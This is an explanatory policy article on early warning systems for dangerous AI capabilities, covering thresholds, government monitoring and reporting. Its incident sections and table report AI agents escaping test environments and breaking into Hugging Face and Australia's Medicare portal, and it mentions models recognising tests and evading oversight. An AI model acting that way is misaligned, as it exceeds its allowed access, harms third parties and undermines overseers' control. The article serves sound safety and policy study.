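# Early warning systems for dangerous AI capabilities: what they would monitor, who would run them and how they would be funded

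## What is an early warning system for dangerous AI capabilities?

An early warning system for dangerous AI capabilities is a standing arrangement for detecting that an AI model has gained, or will soon gain, an ability that could cause severe harm, and for telling the people who can reduce that harm while they still have time. Such abilities include carrying out a major cyberattack and helping someone make a biological weapon. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn their skills during training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that a company can therefore end up with a model that is good at deception, hacking or weapons design without having aimed for one.

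CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, treats a capability as dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a believable path to harm. Explaining uranium enrichment, for example, does not meet this criterion, because the user still lacks centrifuges and uranium. Many of the capabilities that do meet it are dual-use, meaning that they serve protective purposes as well as harmful ones. The standard example is finding flaws in software, which helps people repair a program as well as break into it.

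### From test result to repair

An early warning system has four steps: detect, judge, alert and respond. In an invented example, a company is halfway through training a model when its staff run a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. They give the model the code for old versions of forty widely used programs, each with one serious flaw that the owner has since repaired, and count the flaws it finds. It finds eighteen, up from six for the company's previous model. The testers then give it the current version of a program that controls pumps at water utilities, and it finds a flaw that nobody had recorded.

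Those results could still mean little. The forty old flaws are public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them, and the pump flaw may be impossible to reach from outside a utility's own network. To judge the finding, specialists at a government testing body repeat the exercise with unpublished flaws, confirm that an attacker could use the pump flaw, and work out what different attackers could do with such a model. They conclude that the ability is real and that it would make break-ins easier for a fairly skilled criminal group, though not yet on a severe scale.

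An office responsible for alerts then warns the firm that makes the pump software. It does so privately and well before the model's release, because a public announcement would also inform attackers. The firm writes a fix, which the utilities install. The model's developer guards the model more closely against theft, lets other software owners use it to search their own code for flaws, and releases it once they have fixed the worst ones.

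*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar scenario on a larger scale. Partway through a training run, a developer discovers that its model can exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and reports this to the government. Federal agencies confirm the result and use the model to find and patch weaknesses across several sectors. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model, but its attacks achieve little. The scenario is an illustration and proves nothing, since the one-year gap and the success of the patching are both assumptions. It does show that everything else in such a system depends on having enough time to respond.

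### Lead time and thresholds

Lead time is the interval between a warning and when the danger becomes real. O'Brien and colleagues say defenders keep this time only while at least one of two conditions holds: hostile actors do not know that the ability exists, or they know but have no access to a model that has it. A leak can end the first condition, and theft of the model, a careless release or a rival developer catching up can end the second. If the water utilities need four months to install the repair and attackers will have an equivalent model in three, even an accurate warning came too late.

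AI models can cause harm before their public release. Companies use new models internally, often before the public sees them, and Shevlane and colleagues argued that even this internal deployment could call for testing beforehand, for instance where a coding assistant might slip subtle weaknesses into the company's software. Harm can also occur during testing. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An early warning system that began monitoring only at public release would have missed this incident.

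Before a system can raise an alarm, someone has to set a danger threshold, the level of ability at which severe harm becomes feasible. In CSIS's account, a state or an expert laboratory already has most of what it needs to reach that threshold, a novice has little, and AI supplies some of what is missing. The same model can therefore carry one actor over the threshold and leave another far below it, so a threshold means little unless it specifies the actor and the harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) lists several ways to express a threshold: a test score, a number of flaws found from a given list, a comparison with human skill, or a comparison with what attackers can already do. Whichever is used, experts still have to agree on whether a particular result exceeds the threshold. Suppose that in the pump case they set the danger threshold at thirty flaws out of forty.

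An alarm set at thirty flaws would give no advance notice, so the system uses a lower level, the alert threshold, to leave time to prepare. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies the same principle to a government-led AI project, where the level that triggers a report should be below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. If the alert threshold is fifteen, the new model has crossed it with eighteen. That is twelve more than the previous model, and another increase of that size would bring the count to thirty. With eight months between models, the defenders have about eight months to prepare, provided that the next increase is no bigger than the last.

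This works only if the test includes easy and medium problems as well as hard ones. Shevlane and colleagues ask for a wide range of difficulty so that researchers can track a capability as it approaches a danger threshold. If all forty flaws had been very hard, successive models might have scored zero, zero and then thirty.

The right alert threshold also depends on who receives the alert. Low thresholds produce more reports, and detailed capability reports reveal how far along a company's products are. Shevlane and colleagues worried that this knowledge could push rival developers to rush, and suggested that thresholds for notices between competitors could be high. This concern applies much less to a confidential report to a government office, where a slightly premature notice mainly wastes its readers' time.

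### What a score leaves out

Suppose the model found only nine flaws when given a plain instruction, and found all eighteen only after the testers gave it tools for running code, let it work for several hours and rewrote the instructions. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. If the testers had stopped at nine, they would not have sent an alert. Real models can also have abilities that early tests miss. Shevlane and colleagues cite GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step.

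*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluation as "nascent" and notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after a system's release. Testers may therefore miss an ability that a system has, which makes a low score weaker evidence than a high one. A high score shows that the ability is there once testers have ruled out memorised answers.

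Even a well-elicited score describes the model on its own, whereas most of the feared harms involve people using it. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group the model and another group only the tools everybody already has. CSIS reports two such comparisons from biology. In the first, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. In the second, 153 participants did laboratory work, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed it. The results do not conflict, because writing a procedure and carrying it out are different tasks. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not establish what effect models from late 2026 would have.

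### One name, several arrangements

The phrase "early warning system" has more than one meaning. In May 2023 it meant tests that a company runs on its own models. Shevlane summarised the 2023 paper on the website of his employer, Google DeepMind, in a post titled *An early warning system for novel AI risks*. The paper had twenty-one authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. It dealt with harm on an extreme scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

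They proposed two sets of tests, one for what a model can do and one for its alignment, meaning whether it is inclined to behave as intended or to use its abilities harmfully. Their rule of thumb relies mainly on the capability tests. A model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone will misuse it or that it will misbehave.

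Shevlane and colleagues proposed that testing begin before training. Staff would examine weaker models, either from earlier training runs or built as experiments, to try to predict how the planned model will turn out. They would test again at intervals during training and before release, when outside researchers and auditors would join in. Testing would continue after release, because users find applications that nobody foresaw. A sufficiently worrying result should lead the company to delay or pause training, change its methods or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues called these measures necessary but insufficient. A model might behave well because it recognises a test, and a company that trains a model to pass the tests can no longer use them to measure its risk.

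A company's tests, however good, inform only that company. In June 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, addressed this gap in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. They observed that developers were already testing for dangerous capabilities, but that it was unclear what should happen when a developer found one. They wanted Congress to create a system covering all the leading developers.

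The longer report by O'Brien and colleagues, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, borrows its design from cybersecurity, where whoever finds a flaw tells the software's owner privately before making it public. In the AI version, a "finder" reports to a "coordinator", who passes serious cases to a "defender". Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed starting with a lean "fire alarm" and moving to continuous monitoring if the evidence called for it. They saw no immediate concern in the models of mid-2024, but the cyber incidents of 2026 have since made that judgement out of date. The worry behind the proposal persists. *The Closing Window* (2026) includes a call for mandatory reporting of capabilities, because a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

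Two government bodies already do some of the detecting and judging. The American one, CAISI, is a centre in the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its scientists examine unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to the Financial Express in *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in November ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it had no permanent leader. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests advanced models and informs governments about their risks.

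Incident reporting is often discussed alongside early warning, but it is separate because it begins only after something has gone wrong, such as when a utility reports that intruders have stopped its pumps. Kraprayoon and colleagues thought it valuable but also wanted capability reports, to prevent the worst incidents. Shevlane and colleagues used "incident reporting" differently, to mean sharing worrying test results, which may involve no harm to anyone. Incidents can also serve as warnings. The Hugging Face break-in was strong evidence of what the next models might do, but that evidence came only after the first victim had been harmed.

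### Warnings, forecasts and licences

A warning reports what testers have observed, unlike a forecast, which puts a date or a probability on something that has not happened. People who disagree about dates can therefore still accept a warning. This matters to officials because, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes, expert estimates of AI timelines differ by orders of magnitude, and even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as predicted. The paper instead sets out an if-then approach, in which officials decide in advance which capability triggers which measure and who must take it, without having to predict when the capability will appear.

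An early warning system still requires some forecasting, because an alert threshold of fifteen flaws depends on a guess about how fast models improve. That guess is better than most predictions about AI because it is short-range and starts from a measurement, but it can be wrong. Shevlane and colleagues cautioned that some capabilities emerge only in larger models, with little sign of them in smaller ones. If the count had jumped from six flaws to thirty-two with the company's next model, it would have passed both thresholds at once, leaving no lead time.

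A licence, by contrast, is permission, and a regulator can refuse it. The same test result can be used in either arrangement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes possible consequences of crossing a threshold that range from notifying a regulator to needing its consent, and Shevlane and colleagues expected that mature regimes might require outside approval even for a risky training run. The plan from Kraprayoon and colleagues would oblige a few large developers to report but would not restrict how they conduct their business. Under such a plan, the developer in the pump case could report on Monday and release the model on Friday, which would give the software firm an exact description of the flaw and four days to act on it.

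## Why would a government need its own warning?

The developer in the pump case could have written to the software firm directly. A government office in between costs money, adds a step and creates another place from which the finding could leak. The case for involving a government anyway has four premises:

1. The best evidence about new AI capabilities sits inside a few companies.
2. Those companies use their strongest models internally before release, when outsiders have little chance of noticing what the models can do.
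3. Capabilities can grow faster than defences, so a government that learns of them on release day may learn too late.
4. Only governments hold some of the relevant threat intelligence, and only they have the power to coordinate a response across many organisations.

If all four premises hold, a government needs to learn about some capabilities before the public does. The case for a warning system also depends on companies' voluntary warnings sometimes coming late or not at all, since otherwise the government could rely on them.

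### From public data to company secrets

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments repeatedly measure what AI systems can do. This early version of the argument did not depend on company secrets. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They complained that progress in AI kept surprising governments, as with facial recognition and deepfakes, even though researchers had worked on such technologies for years. They also criticized officials' practice of convening groups of experts to understand AI as slow and haphazard.

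Early warning was one of six uses they saw for the measurements. The computing power used to train a language model, for example, is a rough guide to how much good or harm the model could do. A government that watched where companies were using large amounts of computing power would know who was likely to build the next highly capable system. A jump in published research on AI for cyberattacks could also prompt more spending on cyberdefence.

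Nearly all of this evidence was public. Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to track research papers, follow scores on standard tests and examine products already on the market. In a footnote, they said governments should not seek more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer has, although they accepted that some security work would need classified data or confidential exchanges with industry. They predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap between what companies and officials knew would widen, and policymakers would be caught by surprise and pass laws in a hurry.

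By 2023 less evidence was public. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model that year without disclosing its design or the computing power used to train it. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, described a "foresight gap" in which the British government could not anticipate advances in AI capabilities and so could not prepare for them. They thought policymaking after the launch of ChatGPT had been hasty and panicked, much as the 2021 paper predicted, though Whittlestone co-wrote both, so this is hardly independent confirmation. They also noted that the longer a company tests a model as a precaution before release, the longer a new capability exists without anyone outside the company knowing.

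The proposed remedy was for the leading companies to send voluntary "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a British government unit. A company would file a first version before training a model and fuller versions during training, before release and after release. Ideally, the office would have at least a month's notice of both the training and the release. The reports would cover the tests the company had run, including those for cyber-offence and weapon design, as well as the amount of computing power and the type and location of the chips.

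In the same week, the government announced that three leading companies had promised it early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone did not think this was enough. Officials lacked the expertise to run some of the companies' tests, and using a model does not reveal everything about how its developer built it. Access shortly before release also comes after training has finished, whereas a report could have reached the government months earlier.

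### *The Closing Window*

That timing matters most in the 2026 version of the argument. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about whether governments could still stop or slow AI development if they decided they had to. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, enough that inspectors could plausibly find and monitor them, but running the finished model takes only a few. The finished model is data, about a terabyte for the largest openly available ones, and developers make many copies of it during training. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

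A government that learns of a catastrophically dangerous model only after training has missed the point when the model was easiest to control. Barnett wants governments to receive compulsory reports on capabilities, as well as reports on incidents and chip stocks. Barnett also wants them to protect whistleblowers and consider resident inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants. The warning should come before a model can directly cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, since a model that can automate research could help build dangerous successors.

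Barnett concedes that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return. Researchers cannot yet translate a test score into a level of risk. He concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer evidence. This complicates the case for a warning system, because if no test can identify the critical moment, a government that took the absence of a warning as reassurance could end up worse off than one that had taken precautions. The concession does not rule out a system that catches some dangers and misses others. Such a system would still be worth having, but it would be a poor reason to postpone other measures.

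### How much do only the companies know?

Companies hold evidence that nobody else has, mainly about their newest models. It includes test results for unfinished models and records of what their AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) did during training. But outsiders can study any model already on the market, and what they find may be alarming too. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's latest models after a report on their hacking abilities. According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, older Anthropic models and openly available Chinese ones could already do what the report described.

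According to CyberScoop, open models are about six to eight months behind those of the leading companies. Government staff can therefore study a capability that leading models reached a year ago by downloading and testing open models, without any confidential reports. This is close to what Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. Confidential access is most useful in the months before a capability becomes common.

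For many of those months, the model may be in use only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use lacks the informal alarms that follow a public release, when users complain, researchers run experiments, journalists write stories and competitors look for weaknesses. The internal version can also be riskier. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's code, run programs on its servers or start new training runs.

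It is hard to establish how often this produces something dangerous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls its account of internal systems speculative because outsiders see so little, and leaves open whether companies test these systems as thoroughly as the ones they release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also finds policymakers poorly equipped to measure the risk, and adds that the best way to disclose information about internal models is uncertain. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since regulators need information to oversee internal models, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Recent laws in California and New York require summaries of internal use but not the test data behind them, so outsiders would still struggle to tell whether any internal models are dangerous.

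### Are capabilities outrunning defences?

The most authoritative statement of this premise came on 22 June 2026 from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), their leaders said that the most advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They added that AI was shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack, which made slow repairs more dangerous, especially in operational systems with long update cycles. The water utilities' pumps would be one example.

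Australia's Department of Home Affairs had similarly warned government agencies that AI was cutting attack timelines from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Regan's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* quotes the security researcher Olivia Shen, who expected large companies to cope better than small and medium-sized ones, many of which had invested too little in defence.

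An early report would give defenders more time. Suppose, for illustration, that a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it seven months after the release. A government that hears about the model when internal use begins has three months before attackers can try the released version, and ten before they can run an equivalent without any safeguards. If the government waits for the release announcement, attackers can try the model immediately and run the open equivalent seven months later. If the repairs take two months, defenders can finish before release only with the early report.

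The seven months could turn out to be shorter or longer. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 30,000 chips today would need 10,000 a year from now at the low end of that range. At the high end it would need 500, which many more groups could obtain. Because the range is so wide, a government has reason to want early notice.

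There is also evidence that governments don't need their own warning, some of it from the same officials. The Five Eyes agencies expected AI to help defenders find flaws sooner and respond faster. The Australian advisory told agencies they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix their basic security instead. CyberScoop observed that the Five Eyes' recommendations had hardly changed in decades. If the right response to every new model is to install updates and restrict access, organisations can do that today without an alert about any particular capability.

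That objection is stronger against vague warnings than against a report that a model has found a serious flaw in a named program. The firm that makes the program can learn from such a report what to repair, which it could not learn from general advice. Many organisations have also neglected the basics for years, so it is rash to assume that these will be in place when a new capability arrives. This evidence is also all about cyberattacks. The Five Eyes agencies said nothing about biological weapons, where the defence may be a vaccine, which takes longer to prepare than a software update.

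### What can only a government do?

A company can measure how well its model finds flaws in pump software, but it is unlikely to know that a hostile state has been mapping water utilities or that a criminal group has been trying to buy the ability to find such flaws. The main reason to put a government at the centre of a warning system is that it can combine the two kinds of knowledge.

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, makes this case in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies had a memo about suspicious students at Arizona flight schools, intelligence that two known al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country, and repeated classified reports about an imminent plot, but nobody put them together in time. Easterly wants AI companies and intelligence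 officials to meet every week and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of their combined evidence is.

Her example also counts against the premise, since the US government already held those pieces in 2001. Whittlestone and Clark foresaw a similar failure in AI, in which a government funds a measurement body that is never properly connected to the officials who make decisions. There is also little public evidence that governments know something decisive about AI that companies do not. CyberScoop noted that the Five Eyes statement cited no classified sources and largely matched what independent experts had been saying for months. Intelligence agencies rarely publish their sources, so this is weak evidence that they have none, but outsiders have to take the governments' intelligence advantage largely on trust.

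The power to coordinate is easier to demonstrate. Easterly's agency ran a programme that brought together technology companies, AI developers and infrastructure operators to share sensitive threat information. She admits it was imperfect but says fierce competitors cooperated when the government convened them. Companies can organise some of this themselves. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber let selected defenders use powerful models to look for flaws before attackers do. The claim that "only governments" can act is therefore too strong when it covers helping defenders in general. It is more accurate when it covers forcing companies to act, because an AI company can offer a utility a repair but has no authority to make the utility install it.

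### How long did the news take in 2026?

Until 2026, there was little evidence about whether companies would pass on warnings promptly by themselves. That year, several companies had to report that their models had done unintended things, and the dates in four of those cases give some idea of the delay.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | To the Australian government on 10 September; public by 24 September |
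| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in late July |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Incident in a Google test | May | By September | Confirmed in September |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* places OpenAI's disclosure in late July. Easterly writes that the agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and that OpenAI did not realise for several days that the agents were its own. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026. The breaches had happened during misconfigured security tests.

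The Medicare case is the clearest of the four because the Australian government later gave parliament documents about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Its staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs.

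The company then waited another 29 days. According to the Bot Mutiny blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), it had wanted to give a full account, but later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It eventually emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

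Of the 84 days between the break-in and the email, as many as 55 passed before OpenAI had recorded what happened. A duty to report would not have shortened that period, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed, but it might have removed most of the remaining 29 days. The Australian government caused its own nine-day internal delay, and better reports from companies would not solve that problem.

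CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that such notices were voluntary, and that both said they would welcome a legal duty to give them. The government has promised one, although EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review recommends only that officials consider it.

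The four incidents in the table show an information gap, but they do not establish that any model passed a danger threshold that its developer's tests missed. They also cannot be used to estimate an average delay, because they include only incidents that came to light. News of a test result might travel faster, since staff are waiting for the result of a planned test, whereas OpenAI had to search old records to find the Medicare break-in. But it might also travel more slowly, because a worrying test score has no victim with an obvious claim to be told.

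### Could governments rely on the companies instead?

A sceptic could fairly ask what a government warning system would add, since developers already disclose a good deal. They usually publish test results when they release a model or soon afterwards, and some let government scientists examine models beforehand. There are also outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, which published its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. Companies also have an incentive to warn officials privately, because a disaster involving one of their models would be ruinous for them.

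A government's own warning system would add the most before a model is released, because published results do not cover that period and outside evaluators see only what the company allows. It would also let the government compare companies, which know hardly anything about their rivals' unreleased models. If three companies each saw a sharp rise in the same hacking ability within a few months, each might attribute it to its own training methods. An office that received all three reports would see a trend, and could expect a fourth company, perhaps in another country, to follow.

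A government may still understand less than the firms it monitors. Mulani and Whittlestone accepted this in 2023, when they proposed a team of one policy manager and two technical experts. In the Medicare case, Australia's own systems missed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why. Officials who cannot interpret a technical report may raise a false alarm or do nothing.

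Reports partly answer this objection because they let officials use the companies' expertise without having to match it. Whittlestone and Clark also argued that a government acquires skilled staff by doing this work, and that those staff become useful to other departments. This is plausible, but building up such a staff takes years, and three people could not follow the models of late 2026. The strength of the objection depends on the quality of the office, since a weak one would add little to what companies already disclose.

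Compulsory reporting could also discourage the tests it depends on. If a bad result would bring government scrutiny, a company can avoid that scrutiny by not running the test. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that the government promise to limit how it uses the information, and perhaps protect companies from legal liability for what they report. But a government that promises not to act on a report gives up much of the reason for wanting it. Such promises might keep a cooperative company testing. If a company prefers not to know what its model can do, the government would also have to require the tests themselves.

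## What would the system monitor?

A test result describes one model at one moment, so a government would also want other signs of danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' written safety policies, gave one developer half marks for monitoring. The developer had promised "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The assessment advised the developer to also track signs of risk other than capability.

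An early warning system could monitor seven areas: capability tests, computing power and spending, the automation of AI research, the gap between companies' internal and public models, incidents, attempted misuse, and the progress of foreign and open-weight models. An open-weight model is one that lets anyone download its parameters, the numbers it learns in training.

### Leading and lagging indicators

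A leading indicator changes before the event it helps to predict, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), which draws on a July 2025 workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies this distinction to the automation of AI research. Test scores are a leading indicator because a model must be able to do a task before a company hands the task over to it. Staffing data are a lagging indicator because a company may sideline its researchers some time before its hiring changes.

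The same measurement can lead one event and lag another. In the pump case, the count of eighteen flaws lags the model's hacking ability, which already exists, but leads any attacks people might make with it. A company's order for 30,000 chips leads both, but it doesn't show whether the resulting model will be better at hacking or at some unrelated task. Early signs are often vague in this way, which is the main reason to collect several kinds.

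*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. In its view, indicators are useful because they structure continuing assessment and give officials a shared vocabulary. Alert thresholds are a kind of trip wire, so the warning counts against a system built on them. It applies most to broad indicators, such as the share of AI research done by AI systems, because nobody knows what a given figure implies. It applies less to a test of one skill, particularly if crossing the threshold only obliges an office to look more closely.

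### Capability tests

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that developers report findings on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, and autonomy. The autonomy findings would include signs that a model can copy itself out of the company's systems, acquire resources or avoid oversight. A cyber test can count flaws, as in the pump case. A persuasion test might compare how many people change their minds after talking to a model and after talking to a person, but a danger threshold is harder to set for persuasion because no single conversation does severe harm.

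DualChem, a recent chemistry test, illustrates how much depends on what testers choose to measure. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI worked with CAISSI on the test, which has 600 dual-use questions, meaning that the answers could serve good or bad ends. The roughly 30 leading models tested were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as dual-use.

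A model's skill and its willingness to answer matter for different threats. Its willingness affects what members of the public can do with it. But a thief who has copied the model can try to remove its refusals, and if that works, only the limits of the model's skill would restrict the damage. A correct answer also doesn't prove uplift, which means that the model makes someone more able to cause harm than they would be without it.

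Developers hold the fullest results, and government testers depend on their cooperation. UK AISI gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2026 it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The British AI minister later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The United States has its own framework for evaluating advanced models, but *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish it.

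Testing can also stop for safety reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of them took sustained action against real people. It tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and on 1 October its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation could resume. During the pause, the British government had fewer results of its own on cyber capabilities, the field in which that summer's incidents had occurred.

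Because a low score may only reflect weak testing, Mehta wants each result to come with a measure of the effort behind it, "cumulative red-team hours":

CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

The measure multiplies hours of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, by a weight for the testers' independence and another for their access. The independence weight is at most 1. The access weight runs from 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals to 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. If company staff with an independence weight of 0.5 spend 500 hours testing with full access, their work counts as 250 hours. If outsiders with an independence weight of 1 spend another 500 hours only sending questions, theirs counts as 100. The 1,000 hours of testing therefore count as 350. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, so the exact total means little,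 but the calculation makes weak testing visible.

### Computing power and spending

Officials could get a first hint of a new capability before training starts, because "scaling laws" roughly predict a model's performance from the computing power and data used to train it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes how lawmakers relied on this relationship. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶.

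Developers and cloud companies know how much computing power a project uses, and outsiders can estimate some of it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of what investigators can learn about AI from open sources, suggests watching training loads at leading companies and large computing clusters, and looking for unusual financial activity that might come from automated systems. It concludes that open sources would not be enough for a serious monitoring effort, which would also need other kinds of intelligence.

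A fixed computing threshold goes out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years at the slow end, or about seven months at the fast end. Developers could then reach that capability while staying well below a threshold set at 10²⁶.

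AI progress can also come from sources other than larger runs of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. When Caputo wrote in early 2025, ever-larger runs were reportedly giving disappointing returns, and companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which use more computing power while answering. Regulators could respond by counting all the computing power used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies might, for instance, report any customer who uses more computing power to run a model than its developer used to train it. Caputo accepts that this would be more intrusive, because someone would have to find out what the customer was doing, and that it might not work if dangerous uses need no more computing power than harmless ones.

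### The automation of AI research

If AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, capabilities could arrive faster, which would shorten every other lead time. Participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how likely this is, but broadly agreed that extreme acceleration is possible and could happen in secret inside companies.

A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, sorts the information that would help into five categories. Earlier that year, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposed fourteen metrics, most of which fit into these categories.

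| Category of information | Concrete metrics | Closest of the fourteen metrics |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | Internal models' performance on long or messy tasks; how much data a model needs to learn something new; how much each training method adds to progress | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score |
| Skill at AI research | Scores for coding and chip design, for devising and running experiments, and for directing a team | Scores on research tasks; trials comparing AI alone, people alone and mixed teams |
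| Automation inside each company | Research staff numbers and AI use over time; computing power for AI-designed and human-designed experiments; how often people review delegated work; the gap between internal and public models | Staff surveys; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; researchers' use of time; headcount; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending |
| Risk management and incidents | Risk frameworks, the steps companies take to apply them, and incidents arising from automated research | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches; defects in AI-generated work; real attempts at subversion; lists of what AI may do without approval |
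| Model behaviour specifications | Documents setting out the values and rules that a company trains its model to follow | None directly; tests for misaligned behaviour come nearest |

IFP's list is broader, covering how AI progress works in general and the gap between internal and public models, for which Chan and colleagues have no metric. Chan and colleagues go further on whether people still understand and control the research. For example, a log of subversion attempts records what a model did, rather than what the company wants from it, which is what a behaviour specification records. Chan and colleagues also rate how feasible and how commercially sensitive each metric is, which would help an office decide where to start.

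The two proposals differ on who should see the data. IFP generally prefers publication. It would leave the first three categories to voluntary disclosure and have Congress require the last two. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. These reports could cover AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how computing power is used and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

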